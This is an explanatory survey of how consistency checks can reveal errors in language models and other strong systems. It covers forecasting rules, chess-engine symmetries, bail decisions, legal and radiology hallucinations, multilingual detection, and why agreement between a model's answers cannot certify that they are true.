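Asking a model for the same forecast ten times shows only how stable the forecast is. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, instead asked different questions whose answers must be logically consistent. For example, the probability that women will hold more than half of US Senate seats in 2035 and the probability that they won't must add up to 1. If a model's two answers add up to 1.3, we can tell before 2035 that at least one is wrong. This is still a consistency check, since every answer comes from the same model.

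The researchers tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on four such rules. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2.

| Rule | Sets of questions | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite have probabilities that add up to 1 | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the probability | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
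| A running total, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, never falls | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 seems far worse at Bayes' rule than at the other rules, but part of the gap comes from the scoring. For an event and its opposite, the score is the distance between the sum of their probabilities and 1, so only an error of more than 0.2 counts as a strong violation. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the difference between the two products. If the products are 0.24 and 0.20, the difference is only 0.04, but its square root is 0.2. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing the two models on one rule than for comparing different rules.

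Randomness doesn't explain most of the violations. When Fluri and colleagues asked the same question four times, the variation in the answers accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations they had found by rewording.

### Do violations predict accuracy?

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to ten rules and tested whether inconsistent forecasters are also inaccurate. They measured a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

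Suppose a market uses a model's probabilities as prices, with 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite. One contract pays $1 if the event happens and another pays $1 if it doesn't. A trader who sells both collects $1.10 and pays out exactly $1, whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues assume a market in which prices move as the trader buys or sells, so the guaranteed profit is smaller. If *p* is the probability of the event and *q* the probability of its opposite, the profit is

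*V* = −2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the profit is −2 ln(√0.20 + √0.30), or about 0.01. If the probabilities add up to 1, the profit is zero. The measure penalises errors more heavily near 0 and 1. For probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01, the sum is also off by 0.1, but the profit is about 0.06.

To compare violations with accuracy, the researchers collected 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and used another 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always gives 50% scores 0.25.

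The next table shows how violations correlated with Brier scores across forecasters. A positive number means that forecasters with more violations were less accurate.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Both of two events | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
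| Either of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional rule predicted accuracy best. It requires that P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B). If a candidate has a 0.5 chance of being nominated and a 0.6 chance of winning if nominated, the chance of both must be 0.30.

Part of the correlation arises because stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues therefore also compared Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam that doesn't involve forecasting. The correlation was 0.55 for the questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions. The ten rules combined correlated with Brier scores only slightly more strongly than the MMLU error rates did, while the conditional rule correlated much more strongly. The exact figures may not hold for other models, because the test covered eight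 models in a few set-ups and excluded forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25.

These correlations can help someone choose between two forecasting models, but they don't show which of a model's forecasts are wrong.

Making forecasts more consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate either. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusts the probabilities until they fit together better. Its forecasts violated the targeted rules less often, but their accuracy did not reliably improve. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything would satisfy several of the rules perfectly but be useless. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that a different system improved both consistency and accuracy by examining the model's reasoning on each of the conflicting questions before reconciling the probabilities.

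Simple rules probably catch fewer errors in newer models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested correctly handled mutually exclusive events and events where one includes the other. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028. Researchers can count violations now and compare them with accuracy once the questions resolve.

### Decisions that people can't grade

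In chess, people can see who won but often can't tell which of a superhuman program's moves were mistakes. The rules still provide some checks. If the colours and the positions of the pieces are swapped, the player to move should have the same chance of winning. Without pawns or castling, rotating the board shouldn't change that chance either.

Fluri and colleagues applied these rules to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays far better than any human. It rates a position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Swapping the colours changed the rating by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of 400,000 positions. Rotating or reflecting the board changed it by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 positions, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In one position from a real game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but after that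 move its estimate of that chance fell to zero.

Rare errors like these are easy to miss. When the researchers used an algorithm to search for bad cases instead of drawing positions at random, they found up to nine times as many large failures. A short random test that finds no violations is therefore weak evidence that a strong system makes no serious mistakes.

The same approach works where people disagree about the right decision. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made ten changes to each suspect's criminal record. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail for the original record but granted it for a worse one, so at least one of the two decisions was wrong, whatever the right bail policy is.

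A model that refused bail to everyone would never violate this rule, so the low rate doesn't mean the other 95% of decisions were sound. Fluri and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo did well because each record contained only a few facts, which makes a simple rule easy to apply consistently.

### Closed records

A model has usually not seen private records in training, so the consistency of its answers about them is weak evidence that they are correct. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) isolates this problem with invented company records, such as the dispatch status of a warehouse. Each record has two possible values, and a program picks the true one at random. A model that gives the same value ten times still has only an even chance of being right. The experiment's verification step reads the value from the record rather than asking the model to approve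 it.

A hospital or company can do the same by running a retrieval check inside its own systems and releasing only the result. An outsider who can't arrange that can still look for contradictions in the model's answers, as *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) did for American court cases.

In one study, researchers asked four models 14 kinds of question about federal cases. For nine of these, such as who wrote the majority opinion, they could look up the answer in existing data. The other five included the core legal question and the central holding, which is the principle that later courts take from a case. No database listed answers to these five, so the researchers asked each question twice at temperature 1 and used GPT-4 to judge whether the two answers contradicted each other.

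Dahl and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, and counted only outright contradictions. They didn't treat agreement as a sign of truth because all four models overestimated how often they were right. On average, the models contradicted themselves on at least 59% of questions about the core legal question and 63% of those about the central holding. These rates describe systems from 2023.

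Dahl and colleagues call these figures lower bounds on the hallucination rate, but whether they are depends on what the rate counts. If a model answers 100 questions twice each and contradicts itself on 60, it has given at least one false answer to each of those 60 questions. That guarantees only 60 false answers out of 200, or 30%, so the lower bound for someone who asks once is half the published figure. The actual error rate could be much higher, because two contradictory answers may both be false and some false answers agree with each other.

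Such a count can fall far short, as one of the five tasks shows. When asked what happened to a case after a Supreme Court decision, GPT-4 tended to answer that the litigation ended there. That is often wrong, because the Supreme Court sends many cases back to lower courts. GPT-4 gave the same answer both times, so the method recorded no error.

The court opinions were public, so a current retrieval check could look for the central holding in the text of the opinion, even though no database lists it. Dahl and colleagues' method can also be applied to sealed files, but their results don't show how often models make errors about those files.

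### Obscure subjects and smaller languages

Even public records can be inaccessible. In a 2023 study by Mündler and colleagues, annotators could not settle 35.2% of ChatGPT's self-contradictions using any text they found online.

Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025), in *UZH at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, tested consistency checks in 14 languages. The task was to mark the false words in answers from various open models. In their main method, the model that wrote an answer writes at least 30 more. Software matches each token of the original answer to the closest token in every new answer, and flags the original token if the median similarity falls below a threshold. A second version uses new answers from GPT-4o-mini instead.

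Ten of the languages came with labelled examples for setting the threshold, but Basque, Catalan, Czech and Farsi did not. The score is the number of characters that both the method and the human annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked.

| Method | Ten languages with labelled examples | Four languages without |
|---|---|---|
| Mark every character as false | 37.5% | 26.9% |
| Compare with the same model's answers | 40.9% | 28.1% |
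| Compare with GPT-4o-mini's answers | 46.9% | 41.5% |
| Ask GPT-4o-mini to find the errors, in two steps | 51.7% | 49.9% |

In the four languages without labelled examples, the same-model check scored barely higher than marking every character, and in Basque it scored lower (32.7% against 36.7%). Wastl and colleagues suggest that the missing thresholds caused the drop. However, marking every character also scored about 11 points lower in these languages, so the test itself differed, and the thresholds may explain only part of the drop. Even with labelled examples, the check led by only 3.4 points.

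GPT-4o-mini did much better without using any source, so a second model may be the more useful option when search fails. The study didn't include a retrieval check, so it doesn't show how scarce sources were. Languages with few web pages probably provide less training text too, which could weaken both kinds of check.

### Medical images

An X-ray image contains the evidence for a report, but no text states the right answer. *RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) looks for errors in these reports by checking whether several reports on the same image agree. A model writes one report on a chest X-ray at low temperature and ten at a higher temperature. GPT-4 then counts how many of the ten support each sentence in the first report.

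The comparison follows how radiologists write reports. They often leave out normal findings, so a sampled report that doesn't mention the ribs still counts as supporting "no broken ribs". They usually mention abnormalities, so a sampled report that doesn't mention a fracture counts against a sentence claiming one.

Zhang and colleagues tested two report-writing models, MedVersa and RaDialog. They flagged a MedVersa sentence if fewer than six of the ten reports supported it, and a RaDialog sentence if fewer than four did. In the test, GPT-4 counted a sentence as false if an expert's report on the same image didn't fully support it.

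| | MedVersa | RaDialog |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences tested | 1,428 | 1,355 |
| False sentences | 522 (37%) | 644 (48%) |
| Sentences flagged | 201 | 214 |
| Flagged sentences that were false (precision) | 73% | 71% |
| False sentences that were flagged (recall) | 28% | 24% |

RadFlag's precision is well above the 37% and 48% that random flagging would achieve. But it missed about three quarters of the false sentences, so an unflagged sentence isn't safe to trust. Its detection rate also varied by subject. For MedVersa, it caught 54 of 141 false sentences about devices such as tubes and pacemakers, but only 9 of 72 about the lining of the lungs.

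The labels contain errors too. GPT-4, which supplied them, agreed with clinicians on 84% of 547 sentences. Zhang and colleagues warn that because GPT-4 also scored the sentences, the same mistakes could affect both the scores and the labels, making the results look better than they are.

Comparing reports checks them only against each other. If the model that wrote them consistently mistakes a shadow for fluid, all eleven reports may mention fluid. A radiologist or a separate image model can examine the X-ray itself. *CheXPoT* (2026), for example, uses visual verification to correct finished reports.

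### Mathematics and code

There may be no document that contains the answer to a new mathematical problem. *SelfCheckAgent* (Muhammed, Rabby and Auer, 2025), a project also known as SelfCheck-Eval, tested consistency checks on 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students. GPT-4o wrote five answers to each problem, and the researchers labelled one of the five by comparing it with a human solution. Of the labelled answers, 137 were fully correct and 861 were partly or wholly wrong.

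The table gives areas under the precision-recall curve for three versions of the check. All three use a judge model, as SelfCheckGPT's prompting version does.

| Check and judge model | Finding wrong answers | Finding correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 86.3 | 13.7 |
| SelfCheckAgent, GPT-4o reasoning step by step | 94.9 | 30.6 |
| SelfCheckAgent, GPT-3.5 reasoning step by step | 95.3 | 57.6 |
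| Original SelfCheckGPT prompt, GPT-3.5 | 95.7 | 57.0 |

With GPT-4o as the judge, the new system scored only 8.6 points above chance on wrong answers and only 30.6 on the few correct ones. On GPT-3's biographies, the same version scored 75.0 for accurate sentences, where chance is 27. The older SelfCheckGPT prompt did as well or better, so the new system's extra components brought no clear benefit on this dataset.

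Mathematics often allows a stronger test that needs no document. In the test of rewording, GPT-3.5 gave a wrong answer about whether 3691 is prime, which can be settled with 17 divisions, one for each prime up to 59. A proof checker such as Lean can test whether every step of a formal proof follows from the previous ones, and its result doesn't depend on how many models give the same answer. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original claim.

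Tests can do a similar job for computer code. To check a sorting function, a programmer can run it on many lists and confirm that each result is in order and contains the same items as the original list. The tests can miss an error that appears only on inputs nobody tried, but they don't rely on the model that wrote the code to judge whether it is correct.

### Is a consistency check the only option?

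When no source is available, consistency checks are the natural choice only for someone who can do nothing except send prompts to one model, a condition researchers sometimes leave out. With more access, other signals become available.

Token probabilities can be checked without a source, but Zhang and colleagues found that scores based on them couldn't separate good radiology reports from bad ones, probably because the same finding can be written in many ways.

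Classifiers that read a model's internal states usually need labelled answers, which are hard to obtain without a source. Several methods try to reduce that need. HaloScope, in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), learns from an unknown mixture of true and false unlabelled answers. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) adds a small labelled set to such a mixture. Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, prompt the model to verify a statement, read the model's internal state and use its uncertainty in place of the missing label.

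That stand-in may have the same weakness as a consistency check. If the model is confident about a false statement, the statement will be labelled as probably true in the training data. The internal states could still differ enough for the classifier to correct some of these labels, but testing this requires answers already known to be true or false. A theoretical result also suggests that training requires some labelled errors. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that detection is usually impossible after training only on correct statements, but becomes possible in principle when the detector also learns from labelled false ones.

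A second model is easier to use, as Wastl and colleagues' results suggest, but its agreement isn't independent confirmation. *JuryProbe* (2026) gave panels of judge models altered claims and no sources. The judges tended to miss the same false claims, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.37 for the two main types of alteration. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares a majority vote among several models with repeated answers from one model, and identifies uncorrelated errors as the condition for the panel to work. Strong models' mistakes overlap, which limits how often that condition holds.

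When every answer agrees, there is no rival answer to investigate. *VeriHarness* (2026), which checks long tasks carried out by AI agents, therefore has a separate model suggest how the shared answer could be wrong. That model recalculates totals from the raw data, compares labels with the source files and looks for requirements that every attempt ignored. This works whenever the raw material is available, even if no document states the final answer.

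Experts can also judge a claim without a written source, and later events can show whether a forecast was right. Both methods are slow, so they are better suited to checking a sample of claims than every claim. For AI systems that do scientific research, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) ranks a discussion between similar models below a test that someone can run, a physical experiment or another independent check. This ranking makes sense for other uses too. Agreement is worth using when no stronger check is available or when one would take too long to run on every claim.

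### Setting a threshold without labels

The usual way to choose a detector's cut-off is to try several on labelled examples. RadFlag did this with 300 reports that already had expert versions, so it needed references for setup even though it doesn't need one to check a report on a new X-ray. It aimed to wrongly flag accurate sentences at most 5% of the time, which the paper's formula measures as a share of all sentences. In the MedVersa test, it wrongly flagged 54 of 1,428 sentences, or 3.8%. As a share of accurate sentences alone, the rate was 6.0% for MedVersa and 8.6% for RaDialog.

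Without labels, the best basis for a cut-off is a rule whose violations have a clear meaning. Paleka and colleagues count a violation when the guaranteed profit reaches 0.01, which is the profit when an event and its opposite are given probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. This cut-off can be set without knowing any outcomes, but it is somewhat arbitrary, since a stricter user could choose 0.005.

A user can also ask a question many times in the same wording, measure how much the answers differ, and set the cut-off for reworded questions above that level. This avoids flagging ordinary random variation, but it doesn't show whether answers that vary more than usual are false.

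The cut-off can also depend on the time available for review. If an editor can check 50 claims a day and the model writes 1,000, the detector can flag the 50 most suspicious. This keeps the list manageable, but if 200 of the claims are false, at least 150 will go through unchecked without the user knowing.

Borrowing a threshold from another language is riskier. Wastl and colleagues had no labelled examples for four of their languages. For three of these, they used a threshold they had set for the same model in another language. For Farsi, where the models were also new, they averaged the thresholds from the most closely related language. The same-model check then scored 20.7% in Farsi, while marking everything scored 20.3%.

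Another option is to set the cut-off at the highest score in a batch of answers presumed correct and flag anything above it. *DQS* (2025), a paper on detecting faults in time series, explains that unnoticed errors in the batch raise the maximum and make the cut-off too high. If the correct answers have semantic entropies of up to 0.9 but one unnoticed error has 2.1, the cut-off becomes 2.1 and nearly every later error passes. *DQS* also notes that many supposedly unsupervised methods set their thresholds with labelled data, so a detector described as needing no labels may compute its scores without them but still need them to set the cut-off.

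None of these methods shows what share of the flagged claims is false. To estimate that share, someone has to check at least a small random sample of those claims against an expert's knowledge, a private record or a later outcome.

### Why agreement can't certify truth

A logical check can prove that a model's answers contain an error, but not that any of them is correct. Suppose the true value in the invented warehouse records changes from "dispatched" to "waiting" while the model and the question stay the same. The model's samples will follow the same pattern as before, so no test of those samples alone can detect the change.

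Agreement between samples can still be useful evidence where true answers tend to be more stable than false ones. Its usefulness depends on how often the model repeats true answers and how often it repeats false ones, neither of which can be determined from the samples. Suppose that a model repeats 90% of its true answers and 40% of its false ones in every sample. If 800 of 1,000 answers are true, 720 true and 80 false answers will be unanimous, so a unanimous answer is 90% likely to be true. On a harder subject, where only 300 of the 1,000 are true, 270 true and 280 false answers will be unanimous, so a unanimous answer is only 49% likely to be true.

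Users without a source can't measure either rate on the questions they care about. They have to estimate both from questions with known answers. These questions are often easier or better documented, so the estimates will probably make agreement look more reliable than it is.
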